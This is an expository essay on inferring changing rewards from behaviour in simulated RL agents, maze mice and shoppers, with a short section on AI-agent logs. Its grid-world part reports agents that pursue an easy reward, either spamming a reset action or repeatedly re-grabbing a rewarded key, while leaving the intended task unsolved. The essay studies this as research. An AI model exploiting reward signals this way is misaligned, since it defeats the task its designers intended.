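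In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested how much this matters. The agents learned one of two tasks in small grid worlds. In DoorKey they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, and in KeyCorridor they had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door within 270. The reward for success ranged from 0.1 to 1 and was higher for finishing sooner. Each agent also had three needs, which started at 0.5 and grew at every step up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view relieved the first a little, picking up an object relieved the second (only the key in KeyCorridor), and opening or closing a door relieved the third (only opening the locked door in KeyCorridor). The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75.

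In half the DoorKey runs, Metoyer made an action that normally does nothing reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, they learned to solve it in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

The agents could earn more reward by solving the task than by abandoning it. Because the rewards from needs cancel, an episode that does not solve the task can earn at most the starting drive of 0.75, however often the agent presses the reset. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found a solving path worth at least 1.46 in every layout. The best paths used the reset once or twice. With faster-growing needs in DoorKey, they always used it twice, at the start and again just before the goal, when the needs had no time to grow back. The calculation assumes an agent that can see the whole layout,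 whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven window. Most agents without the reset still learned the task with that window.

Agents with the reset action ended up choosing almost at random among their seven actions. In DoorKey their needs stayed low, and they collected 93–96% of the 0.75. An observer who fitted a logit model to these choices would infer that all seven actions were worth nearly the same and that the goal was worth nothing, even though reaching it earned more reward than all the relief available.

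The observer would also misjudge the reset. An agent choosing at random would use it on 14% of steps. When needs grew slowly, agents used it on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on a setting of the learning algorithm, so they would appear to dislike it mildly. When needs grew four times as fast, they used it on 27% or 19% of steps and would appear to like it. The reset did the same thing in both cases, but its reward depended on how much the needs had grown since it was last used. Sixteen steps after one reset, if nothing else has relieved the needs, the next gives a reward of 0.03 at the slow rate and 0.48 at the fast rate.

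Metoyer suggests that pressing the reset almost at random already collects most of the available relief, so the reward from needs mainly teaches the agent when to press, while rewards from the goal are too rare to outweigh it. The experiments did not test this explanation, but penalising each press did lead agents to solve the task again. They solved DoorKey in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. The reward for reaching the goal was the same throughout, but an observer who assumed optimal behaviour would conclude that only the agents facing the higher penalty cared about the goal.

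### The agents that kept picking up the key

Some agents without the reset action failed in a way that looks much more purposeful. In one set of ten DoorKey runs, Metoyer made the needs grow by 0.05 per step. One agent learned to solve the task. The other nine kept dropping the key and picking it up again until time ran out, and these two actions made up about half of the actions they attempted.

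An observer who assumed these nine agents behaved optimally would infer that they valued picking up the key more than reaching the goal. A small fixed reward for each pick-up would be enough to explain their behavior. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.02 every second step adds up to about 1, the maximum reward for reaching the goal.

The true rewards rank the two in the opposite order. The nine agents' discounted return averaged −0.94, while the best solving path had a return of at least 0.97 on every layout. Once an agent is in the loop, dropping the key lets the need to grasp grow to 0.05, which lowers the reward by 0.0025, and picking the key up again adds back the 0.0025. Meanwhile, the other two needs rise almost to their maximum.

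Metoyer also trained agents without internal needs that received a fixed reward for every pick-up. All twenty learned to re-grab the key, about 297 times per episode, for a total reward of about 77. Both groups repeated this conspicuous behaviour, but only the agents without needs had a reward that made it worthwhile, so the observer's inference would be correct for them.

The learning algorithm alone could produce the difference between re-grabbing and solving. One common setting rescales how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, relative to the other actions in the same batch of experience. When Metoyer halved the rate at which needs grew, 27 of 60 agents trained with this setting became re-grabbers, compared with none of 60 trained without it, although both groups had the same rewards. In KeyCorridor, re-grabbing appeared early in training and nearly always disappeared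 later, so an observer's findings would also depend on when they looked.

More detailed evidence can help separate such explanations. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) trained simulated agents on 20 kinds of internal reward and compared them with fruit flies. Some rewards reproduced the flies' average tendency to turn left or right but failed to produce a brain signal that predicts the flies' turns seconds in advance. In an artificial agent, an experimenter can also change the need directly. Metoyer's agents received their needs as an input, so holding the need to grasp at zero would show whether their pick-ups depended on it.

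### Novelty bonuses

Many reinforcement-learning agents receive extra reward for visiting unfamiliar places. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes the simplest version, a bonus that falls as the number of visits rises. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give a common formula:

bonus = β / √N

Here N is the number of visits to the place and β sets the size of the bonus. If β = 1 and N includes the current visit, the bonus is 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.5 for the first four visits, and 0.1 for the hundredth.

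A bonus that shrinks as the visit count rises builds habituation into the reward. Unlike a need, which grows back after the agent relieves it, the bonus does not recover unless the designer resets the counts, as some do at the start of every episode. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) makes the related point that internal needs continue to constrain behaviour when nothing in the environment is new.

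Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms. Room A always gives 0.2 more reward than room B, both also give the novelty bonus with β = 1, and the agent picks whichever room is currently worth more. It picks B in three of its first ten choices, seven of the next ninety and eight of the nine hundred after that. An observer who cannot see the visit counts and fits a stationary logit model to each period would estimate the gap in favour of A as 0.8, then 2.5, then 4.7. The agent would seem to prefer A more and more strongly, although the difference in reward, apart from the novelty bonus, was 0.2 throughout.

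If the agent made its choices with logit noise, the estimate would settle near the correct 0.2 once both bonuses had faded. Habituation would then distort the estimate less in the long run than satiation, which keeps affecting choices however long the record is. The fit would still fail when something new appeared. If a room C with no lasting reward opened after the first thousand choices, the noiseless agent would pick it eighteen times in a row before going back to A. The observer would probably conclude that C was the best room, although it is no better than B.

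Adding the visit counts to the state makes the reward stationary again. An observer with a complete record can work out the counts, but a record that starts late is a bigger problem here than with a decaying stock. In the bandit example, the stock halves at every step, so the observer can estimate it from the last few choices. Visit counts don't decay, so the observer's count stays too low by the number of visits missing from the record. If the record leaves out the first hundred visits to a room, the observer will expect the next visit to earn a bonus of 1 when it actually earns 0.1.

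The agent often cannot see the counts either. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that its reward then changes for reasons it cannot observe, so standard learning algorithms may settle on poor behaviour. They added the counts to what the agent sees and tested it in a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions. Three learning algorithms, including one with a memory that could in principle have kept count itself, came close to the best possible result only when they were given the counts. When an agent lacks the counts, an observer who models the bonus correctly can still go wrong by assuming that the agent responds to it optimally.

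In larger environments an agent rarely sees exactly the same thing twice, so designers often replace visit counts with a neural network's estimate of how unfamiliar a place is. The bonus then depends on the network's weights, which change during training, so even an observer with a perfect record of the agent's visits couldn't calculate it without the network.

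## Mice in a maze: inferring rewards that depend on recent history

Metoyer knew the needs of each simulated agent, but researchers studying animals must infer changing rewards from behaviour alone. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced one method for this, SWIRL (switching IRL), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*.

Much of the evidence comes from one experiment, in which ten water-restricted mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. A port at one dead end gave them water at most once every 90 seconds.

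Over a night, such a mouse heads for both the port and the entrance many times. Suppose that at one junction the port is to the left and the entrance to the right, and that the mouse follows its current motive 95% of the time. If it is thirsty on half its visits, it turns left half the time. A single fixed reward fitted to these turns would make the port and the entrance equally attractive and give each turn a probability of 0.5, although the mouse is rarely undecided.

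Researchers measure this kind of failure with the held-out log-likelihood. They fit a model to part of the data, then average the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each move in the rest. A perfect prediction scores 0. In this example the fixed-reward model scores −0.69, and a model given the motive on each visit would score −0.20.

### Earlier models with changing rewards

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift. Their method, Dynamic IRL, uses a few "goal maps", each of which gives every place in the maze a reward. With two maps,

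reward of place s at time t = α₁(t) × map₁(s) + α₂(t) × map₂(s)

where the weights α change smoothly over time. For the thirsty mice, the method found a water map and a home map. The weight on water started high and fell, and home became more rewarding than water about six seconds into a trip.

All trips share the same weights, so the reward depends on the time since the trip began and not on what the mouse has done. At second 8, the model assigns the same reward to a mouse that has already drunk and one still looking for the port. The method therefore needs similar trips, so Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select 200. The smooth decline doesn't show that any mouse changes smoothly. If every mouse switched abruptly from water to home, but at different moments, the shared weight would still fall gradually.

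*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes abrupt switches instead. In its method, HIQL, the animal is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own fixed reward. A table gives the probability of switching between modes at each step. In the maze data, HIQL found a "thirsty" mode and a "tired" mode, and it predicted held-out moves better than Dynamic IRL did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that motives probably change in steps. But in their simulated test, HIQL beat Dynamic IRL even when both methods had only one reward to fit, so some of its advantage comes from the way it computes rewards.

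HIQL's switching table does not depend on the animal's location, so under this model a mouse is as likely to stop being thirsty halfway to the port as just after drinking.

### How SWIRL works

SWIRL keeps the hidden modes and makes two changes. The probability of switching now depends on where the animal is, and the reward within a mode can depend on where it has just been:

probability of the next mode = P(z′ | z, s)

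reward in mode z = r_z(current location, previous location)

Ke and colleagues reason that a mouse still near the port after drinking will probably look for another goal, while a mouse far from the port has been away for some time and may be thirsty again. Location is therefore a proxy for the time since the last drink. SWIRL has no variable that tracks accumulated satiation, so two mice in the same mode at the same junction have the same chance of becoming thirsty, even if one drank two minutes ago and the other an hour ago.

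The observer sees neither the modes nor the rewards, but could easily estimate either one if the other were known. SWIRL starts from a guess and estimates each in turn from the latest estimate of the other, a procedure called expectation-maximisation.

1. For each mode, compute how an agent with the current estimate of that mode's reward would move, using the logit rule and the map of the maze.
2. Use those predictions to calculate the probability that the mouse was in each mode at each step.
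3. Adjust the rewards and switching probabilities to make the observed moves more likely, giving each step a weight in each mode equal to its probability from step 2. Then return to step 1.

Suppose the water and home modes are equally likely at first. One left turn at the junction described above raises the probability of the water mode to 95%. If a mode has a 90% chance of lasting to the next step, that probability falls to 86% before the next junction, and a second turn towards the port raises it to 99%. The calculation also uses later moves, so if the mouse reaches the port ten steps later, that raises the probability that it was in the water mode all along. The fit usually settles after 50 to 100 rounds.

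### The comparisons

Ke and colleagues compared four versions of their model with an ordinary single-reward method, maximum entropy IRL. I-1 has the same structure as HIQL.

| Model | Hidden modes | Switching depends on location | Locations in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | one | no | current |
| I-1 | several | no | current |
| I-2 | several | no | current and previous |
| S-1 | several | yes | current |
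| S-2 | several | yes | current and previous |

The first test used a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid, which switched between wanting water and wanting to go home. In its water mode, the agent earned a reward for arriving at the water and for leaving it, but not for staying there. S-1 and S-2 both identified the agent's mode reliably, while I-1 and I-2 were less accurate. Only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately. Location-dependent switching was therefore enough to identify the modes but not the rewards. S-2 has the same structure as the simulated agent, so this test checks the fitting procedure and cannot show that mice work the same way.

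For the real maze, Ke and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 moves. All four versions predicted held-out moves better than the single-reward method, and both location-dependent switching and the second location in the reward improved the prediction. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, report a score of −0.73 for S-2 on the same data and −0.87 for their own model with only one mode. These scores mean that S-2 typically assigned a probability of 48% to the move the mouse made and the one-mode model assigned 42%, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

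The difference of 0.14 reflects the combined effects of the modes, the location-dependent switching and the second location, and possibly differences between the two fitting methods. None of the comparison models had a single mode and a two-location reward, so the ablations show that the second location helps a model that already has modes, but not how much it would help alone.

S-2 found a water mode, a home mode and an explore mode. In the water mode, reaching the port was highly rewarding wherever the mouse had come from. In the explore mode, the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.7 for arriving at the port, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. With S-2, visits to the port consistently came near the end of water-mode segments, whereas the other versions produced some water-mode segments with no visit to the port.

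The third data set came from mice in an empty arena with no explicit reward. Software had divided their behaviour into short units such as sniffing, grooming and pausing, and the models predicted each unit from the one before. The single-reward method scored −2.206, about the same as giving all nine units equal probability (−2.197). All four SWIRL versions did better than this method and better than two standard models that segment behaviour without inferring rewards. But adding the previous unit to the reward made predictions worse. S-1 did best, with five modes. Two modes that favoured pausing became more common later in the recordings.

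### Where the memory is

Within a mode, an agent that follows S-2's rewards chooses its next move without using any memory, so the improvement from S-1 to S-2 in the maze does not show that mice remember where they have been. The previous and current locations in S-2's reward together describe one move. When a mouse at node B decides where to go next, the way it reached B affects only a reward it has already received. The moves available from B, and their rewards, are the same whether it came from A or from C.

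S-2 improves on S-1 by rewarding moves as well as places, which ordinary IRL can also do by attaching rewards to actions. The previous location can affect the next move only if the reward depends on at least three locations. Ke and colleagues also fitted S-3 and S-4, which use three and four locations. Both predicted held-out moves better than S-2, which is stronger evidence of memory within a mode. In the arena, S-1's reward already covered both the current unit and the next one, so S-2 did add memory, but this did not help.

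The reward values at the port are also less certain than they look. When rewards attach to moves, an observer can add a shaping term without changing any behaviour, as in the previous section. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Ke and colleagues use, giving the port a potential of 0.2 and every other place 0 makes arriving worth 0.89, leaving 0.80 and staying 0.39. An agent in explore mode would behave as before, but arriving would now seem better than leaving.

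### Switches or a stock

A model that switches between modes can give the same choice probabilities as one with a stock that changes gradually. Suppose a mouse becomes less thirsty over several drinks, and its probability of turning towards the port falls from 0.95 to 0.5 and then to 0.05. A model with two modes, where this probability is 0.95 in the water mode and 0.05 in the other, gives the same results if the chance of being in the water mode falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.

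The two explanations imply different correlations between successive choices. At the halfway point, a mouse with a stock would choose left or right almost independently on each visit, so two successive turns would match about half the time. If the mouse were in one of two lasting modes, successive turns would match about 90% of the time. This test is harder to apply within a single trip, because a mouse heading for the port will make several consistent turns under either explanation.

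A stock can also cause the switches. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that gave up on its goal after running into barriers. The stock was a hidden counter that rose by one at each barrier, and the probability of switching was 0.15 times the count, up to a maximum of 0.9. About a third of such agents would still be pursuing the goal after three barriers. HIQL, which has no counter, predicted held-out moves almost as well as PRISM, Sheng and colleagues' method, but recovered the "abandon" motive less accurately. A model can therefore predict moves well and still misrepresent why the agent switches.

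PRISM assigns the modes with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the record from step to step. The rewards within each mode have no memory. In the maze, PRISM found the same three modes as SWIRL and scored −0.65, compared with −0.73 for S-2. PRISM's score is not a pure prediction, because its network receives the mouse's current move before assigning a mode to that move. The comparison with S-2 is therefore unfair, and it doesn't show that a model needs memory only for switching between modes.

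Prediction scores are also not enough to determine how many motives there are. PRISM's score improved with every added mode, reaching −0.52 with six. When Ke and colleagues gave S-2 a fourth mode, it mainly split exploring into two modes with similar rewards. The amount of data can also affect how many changes a method finds. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for the fewest reward changes that explain the behaviour. In simulations with five true changes, it found fewer when data were scarce and never found more than five.

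Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, use a newer method that allows rewards either to switch abruptly or to change gradually. They found that mice hunting crickets switched among a small set of objectives, and that rewards changed in mice learning a labyrinth with cues.

### Changes in reward or in knowledge

Ke and colleagues point out that a mouse has a good reason to leave the port after drinking, since it will get no more water there for up to 90 seconds. A mouse that valued water equally at all times would leave too. SWIRL's state includes the mouse's location but not whether the port is ready, so the model can represent the wait only as a change in reward or mode. Adding the time left on the port's timer to the state might remove some of the apparent history-dependence.

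Limited knowledge of the maze could also explain why S-3 and S-4 did better. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse may not know the whole maze and may use its recent path to decide where to go. Its policy would then depend on history even if its reward did not. A habit of alternating left and right turns would have a similar effect.

The distinction is clearer in another experiment that Zhu and colleagues analysed. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse chose correctly about 75% of the time, the water moved to the other spout. HIQL predicted held-out choices best when it used the last three choices and their outcomes. But a mouse with a constant desire for water should also use recent outcomes, because they show which spout is working.

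Brain recordings offer a separate check on whether an inferred reward corresponds to anything inside the animal. In the arena, the rewards for two of SWIRL's five modes correlated with dopamine levels at 0.40 and 0.48, and the other three at between 0.04 and 0.27. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in dopamine. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits a distribution of possible rewards, instead of single values, to data from the same experiment. Its estimates follow dopamine more closely than those of single-value methods.

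### Applying the method to an AI agent's logs

An AI agent's log is often more complete than a recording of a mouse, and developers can produce thousands of similar runs. Mode-switching models could divide such logs into stretches with different apparent aims. For example, a coding agent might read files for a while, then edit them, then run tests.

These stretches don't necessarily reflect changes in what the agent values. Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of robot arms and found four phases, which they labelled "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". They take this as a sign that artificial agents also switch between goals, but people were operating the arms remotely. A person who wanted only to move a cup would go through the same phases. Likewise, a coding agent whose only reward came from passing the tests would still have to read and edit code first.

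The main version of SWIRL also requires information about where each action leads. In a maze the map provides this, but an observer often cannot predict what a web search or a command will return, and a wrong guess would distort the inferred rewards. Ke and colleagues tested a version that does not need the map. On the simulated grid, its inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ones and were noisier than the main version's.

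Both versions also need situations that recur. The maze has 127 locations, and mice return to them constantly. Sheng and colleagues had to group images from robot video into 2,048 types to get repeats, and even then about a quarter of the types in a typical recording appeared only once. A language-model agent's state may never recur if it includes the agent's whole context, so the observer must decide which differences between contexts to ignore.

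The animal studies offer no standard memory length to copy. Of the lengths tested, four locations worked best in the maze, three trials at the spouts, and a single behavioural unit in the arena. Longer memories quickly require many more parameters, but a short memory misses events that matter long afterwards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers "reward machines", which keep track of important events however long ago they happened. For example, a reward machine could represent an agent that values opening a door only after it has found the key.

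The right length also depends on what counts as one step in the log. In the arena data, researchers had merged consecutive identical units, so a mouse that groomed for a long time and one that groomed briefly could produce the same record. Ke and colleagues suspect that the merging made the effects of history harder to detect. It also removed every immediate repetition, where habit formation would be easiest to see. If an AI agent's repeated tool calls were merged in the same way, an agent that called one tool ten times before switching would look the same as one that switched after a single call.

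## Household purchases: telling habits from stable tastes

A household that buys the same coffee every week may have formed a habit, or it may have liked that coffee best all along. The economist James Heckman analysed this distinction in 1981. With state dependence, buying the coffee once changes the probability of buying it again. With heterogeneity, households differ in their lasting tastes, so their purchases repeat even though no purchase affects the next one. Economists often have short records from thousands of households, and pooling them makes the two explanations easy to confuse.

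### Two towns with the same sales

Suppose shops in two towns sell coffee brands A and B at the same price. In the first town nobody forms habits. Half the shoppers prefer A and buy it 80% of the time, and the other half buy B 80% of the time. In the second town nobody has a lasting preference, but each shopper has a 68% chance of buying whichever brand they bought last.

In both towns, each brand has half the market and 68% of purchases repeat the previous one (in the first town, 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A logit model that assumes everyone has the same tastes and adds a bonus for the brand they bought last would estimate a bonus of 0.75 in both towns, although the true bonus in the first town is zero.

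Longer sequences do differ between the towns. In the first town, a shopper has a 76% chance of buying A after buying it twice in a row, but a 50% chance after buying B and then A. In the second town, the chance is 68% in both cases. But this difference doesn't prove that the first town has no habits, because a habit that builds up over several purchases would also make another A more likely after two As than after a B and an A.

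An outside event that changes a single purchase is more informative. Suppose A is free for a week and everyone takes it. A week later, at the usual prices, 50% of shoppers in the first town buy A, compared with 68% in the second.

### Discounts, shortages and unknown starting points

Real shops rarely give coffee away but often cut prices briefly, so economists usually estimate state dependence from these price changes. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied purchases of packaged goods while allowing tastes to vary flexibly between households. This flexibility matters because a model that assumes most households have close to one typical taste fits the first town badly, and the error can show up as a bonus for the last brand bought.

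Even when the model let tastes vary flexibly across households, households were more likely to buy a product they had bought before. Dubé and colleagues also ruled out temporary changes in taste that last for several purchases, such as a month with a guest who drinks only A. They then considered three ways one purchase could cause the next. It could change the household's preferences, and so its utility, or it could leave utility unchanged and either save the household the effort of searching the shelves again or teach it what the product is like.

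Shortages offer a different test, because an empty shelf forces a household to switch brands regardless of price. Levine and Seiler (2023), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, studied bottled water, which sells out before hurricanes. Households bought different brands during the shortages but returned to their earlier pattern immediately afterwards, and Levine and Seiler could not reject the hypothesis that past purchases had no effect on later choices. They contrast this result with findings from the usual method, which relies on price changes. The result doesn't show that habits are rare in general. People may grow attached to coffee more easily than to water, and hurried purchases before a storm may not be typical.

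The estimates also depend on what households did before the record began. In the first town, most shoppers who prefer A will have bought A just before it begins. An analyst who treats their starting brand as unrelated to their tastes will misjudge how much of the later repetition comes from habit. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) found that common shortcuts for handling the starting point can bias the estimate by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and that some bias is likely even in fairly long records. They treat the starting states as unknowns and estimate them along with the rest of the model.

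### How much can choices show without a model of taste?

All of these estimates rely on assumptions about how tastes vary. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) examined what can be learned without those assumptions. For each purchase, they consider which brand the household would have chosen after every possible previous purchase. Brand loyalty exists if the choice would change in favour of the brand bought last. But only one purchase actually came immediately before, so the record shows only one of these choices.

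Kong and colleagues prove that choices alone can never rule out zero loyalty. If a household buys A, A, B and A, it may have wanted those brands on those occasions regardless of what it had bought before. Ruling this out requires further assumptions, such as that households' behaviour follows a stable pattern over time.

With such assumptions, Kong and colleagues bounded the effect of loyalty: across several categories of packaged goods, it accounted for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices. In some categories it explained over 90% of repeat purchases. The bounds are wide, but they support a real effect of past purchases in at least some markets. Kong and colleagues also found evidence against search and learning as the cause.

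Kong and colleagues used prices to test whether households anticipate becoming loyal to what they buy. Suppose a household is choosing between buying A and buying nothing. The price of B has no direct effect on the value of either option. But if B is cheap today, it may well be cheap next week too, so a household that expects to become attached to A has a reason not to buy A now. If the price of B changes the odds of buying A rather than nothing, the household is looking ahead. They found that households do look ahead, but discount the future more heavily than the real interest rate would suggest.

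### Rational addiction, and addiction to milk

Long before this, economists had proposed that people plan for their habits. Becker and Murphy published a theory of rational addiction in 1988, and *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (Demuynck and Verriest, 2012) describes it in detail. In this theory, a smoker has a stock of past smoking, which builds up and fades like the stock in the rebounding bandit, with γ as the share that carries over. A larger stock makes the smoker worse off overall but makes the next cigarette worth more. The smoker knows this and chooses a lifetime plan that balances the pleasure of each cigarette against its price and all its later effects.

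The theory predicts that if the government announces a tobacco tax for next year, a rational addict will start smoking less now, because a habit will be more expensive to maintain. Simpler accounts of habit don't predict this. In 1994 Becker, Grossman and Murphy developed what became the standard test of this prediction. They estimated how cigarette consumption in one year depends on prices and on consumption in the years before and after. A positive coefficient on past consumption indicates a habit, and one on future consumption indicates planning. Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives the smoker's discount factor.

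Researchers later applied the test to alcohol, cocaine, caffeine and cinema visits, among other things. Demuynck and Verriest cite a 2000 review in which Ferguson observed that nearly every study had confirmed the theory's main predictions. These results might mean that the theory is right, or that almost anything passes the test.

*An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) gives evidence for the second possibility. By the test's standard, milk was more addictive than cigarettes. According to Demuynck and Verriest, Auld and Grootendorst showed that the test tends to indicate addiction wherever researchers apply it to population totals that change slowly from year to year.

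Suppose that milk consumption drifts with fashion, so that each year's distance from the average is 0.9 times last year's plus a random change. Nobody has a habit or plans ahead. But the years before and after a year of high consumption are usually high too, so regressing this year's consumption on last year's and next year's gives each a coefficient of 0.50. An analyst who relied on the standard test would conclude that milk drinkers are strongly addicted and value the future as much as the present.

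### A test without a formula for utility

The standard test also assumes a quadratic formula for utility. Crawford's *Habits Revealed* (2009) develops a test based on revealed preference that needs no formula. The analyst checks whether any utility function, within broad limits, would make the household's purchases optimal. Crawford also tests each household separately, so lasting differences between households cannot be mistaken for habits.

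In the simplest version, utility depends on what the household consumes this quarter and on how much tobacco it consumed last quarter. The household plans its spending with full knowledge of future prices, and buys tobacco up to the point where

P_t = a_t + βb_(t+1)

Here P_t is the price of tobacco in quarter t, adjusted for interest and for the household's impatience, a_t is the value to the household of one more unit in that quarter, b_(t+1) is the effect of that unit on the household's utility in the next quarter, and β is the discount factor. If a pack costs 4 and smoking it will lower next quarter's utility by the equivalent of 1 after discounting, the pack must be worth 5 to the smoker now. An observer who assumed a stationary utility would put its value at 4.

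Nobody can observe a or b directly. The household passes the test if some set of values satisfies the price equation and also satisfies, for every pair of quarters s and t,

u_s − u_t ≤ p_t(x_s − x_t) + a_t(q_s − q_t) + b_t(q_(s−1) − q_(t−1))

where u is the utility of a quarter, q is the amount of tobacco, and x and p are the amounts and adjusted prices of everything else. (Crawford states an equivalent condition, and this pairwise form follows Demuynck and Verriest.) In words, moving from quarter t's consumption to quarter s's cannot raise utility by more than the differences in amounts are worth at quarter t's values. This must hold if each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. Without habits, every b is zero and a_t equals the price.

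Suppose β is 1 and a household buys 10 packs at a price of 4 in one quarter, then 12 packs at 5 in the next. Its other purchases and their prices stay the same. Without habits, the first quarter's price implies that the two extra packs add at most 8 to utility, and the second quarter's implies that they add at least 10. These cannot both be true, so the household's purchases don't fit a model without habits.

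If we allow for habits and assume that the household bought 6 packs in the quarter before the record begins, the inequalities can hold. For example, they hold if each pack from the first quarter lowers utility in the second by 1 and no other past pack has any effect. Smoking a pack in the first quarter is then worth 5 to the household, which is the price of 4 plus the later harm of 1. Utility in the second quarter can be at most 10 higher than in the first, based on the first quarter's values, and must be at least 6 higher, based on the second's. Any harm of at least a third of a unit per pack would also work.

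Linear programming, a standard computer method, can determine whether suitable values exist for a given discount factor. Crawford repeats the calculation for eleven discount factors between 0.95 and 1, and a household passes if suitable values exist for at least one of them.

### Spanish smokers and random shoppers

Crawford applied the test to a Spanish survey, run between 1985 and 1997, that recorded each household's spending every quarter for up to eight quarters. The sample was 2,388 couples who bought tobacco, with the husband working full time and the wife outside the labour force. Restricting the sample by employment limited the chance that changes in working hours would look like changes in taste.

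Allowing for one quarter of habit raised the pass rate from 4.6% to 24.4%, and allowing for two quarters raised it to 91.3%. Adding an effect can never lower the pass rate, though, because it gives the analyst more unknown values to choose. These rates are therefore best compared with those of simulated households that divide their money at random.

Demuynck and Verriest made the same comparison for 671 surveyed households that bought tobacco in all eight quarters. They also tested a model in which utility depends on a single stock, as in Becker and Murphy's theory. The one-quarter model is the special case in which none of the stock carries over. The table shows how many real and random households passed.

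| Past tobacco that affects utility | 2,388 households: real | 2,388 households: random | 671 households: real | 671 households: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Previous quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 22.6% |
| Previous two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| A single decaying stock | not tested | not tested | 52.6% | 37.6% |

In Crawford's sample, real households passed the one-quarter test no more often than random households did. The two-quarter model fits nearly every smoker's purchases, but it would also fit those of most random households. In the smaller sample, the stock model has the largest advantage over chance, at 15 percentage points, even though the two-quarter model has a much higher pass rate. The stock model does better because it includes older purchases without giving each one a separate effect.

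The evidence for the stock model is still modest. Demuynck and Verriest had no record of smoking before the survey, so they estimated each household's starting stock mainly from its first two purchases. Their choice of γ mattered less. They used values from 0 to 0.3 in the main test, reasoning that the effects of tobacco wear off fairly quickly, and other ranges did not significantly change the results.

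Many households may have failed the tests for reasons unrelated to habit. Crawford used national prices and an average interest rate, but households pay different prices and borrow on different terms. Half the households that failed the one-quarter test would have passed if their own interest rate had differed from the average by about half a percentage point. A household that cannot borrow can also look as if its tastes have changed, because it buys less whenever money is short. When Demuynck and Verriest allowed for limits on borrowing, the one-quarter model's pass rate rose from 25.9% to 74.2%, but the rate for random households also rose, to 70.5%.

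Crawford also ran a test with a stationary utility that takes each quarter's total spending as given. A household fails if its choices contradict each other, for instance if it picks basket A when basket B is cheaper and later picks B when A is cheaper. About 97% of households passed, as did 96% of random ones. Crawford suggests prices may have varied too little to create many chances for a contradiction. A high pass rate for stationary utility can therefore be as uninformative as a high pass rate for habits.

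### Habit or anticipation

Even a demanding test may not show whether earlier choices affect the value of later ones or the reverse. A violinist who rehearses on Monday and performs on Tuesday may enjoy the performance more because of the rehearsal, or the rehearsal more because of the performance to come. Utility depends on today's and yesterday's activities in the first case, and on today's and tomorrow's in the second.

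Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, prove that no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can separate these two explanations. If a habit utility u explains the record, then so does the anticipation utility

v(today, tomorrow) = β × u(tomorrow, today)

This moves the violinist's extra enjoyment from Tuesday to Monday. Enjoyment counts for more in the lifetime total when it comes sooner, and multiplying by β exactly cancels that advantage. Apart from the days at either end of the record, every plan has the same total value under both utilities, so the same plan is best under both. The argument also works in reverse, and for longer memories.

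The proof depends on assuming little about utility. The equivalence can fail if the analyst restricts the shape of the utility function or knows what happened before and after the recorded period. It also fails for a single stock that includes the whole history of consumption. Demuynck and Verriest's stock model therefore has a second advantage over models that give each past quarter its own effect.

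The proof also assumes that the agent foresees everything, so an unexpected event could help tell the explanations apart. If a burst pipe prevents Monday's rehearsal, a violinist with a habit utility will find Tuesday's performance less attractive. A violinist who only enjoys looking forward to things loses only Monday's enjoyment, and the missed rehearsal doesn't affect the decision on Tuesday to perform.

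### Sugar and salt in breakfast cereal

People may form habits around an attribute that many products share. Someone used to sweet cereal might keep buying sweet cereals while changing brands often. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (Auer, 2026) extends Crawford's test to such attributes. The paper models each cereal as a bundle of 23 measured characteristics, including sugar, fibre and whether it contains nuts, and allows past consumption of some of these to affect utility.

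Auer uses a two-period example to show why this matters for predictions. A consumer with a sugar habit buys 2 units in the first period and 3 in the second, at a price of 1 each time. A tax of 0.3 in the first period lowers the first purchase to 1.8. It also lowers the second to 2.9, although the tax has ended, because buying less in the first period weakened the habit. A stationary model could match the first response exactly but would still predict a second purchase of 3.

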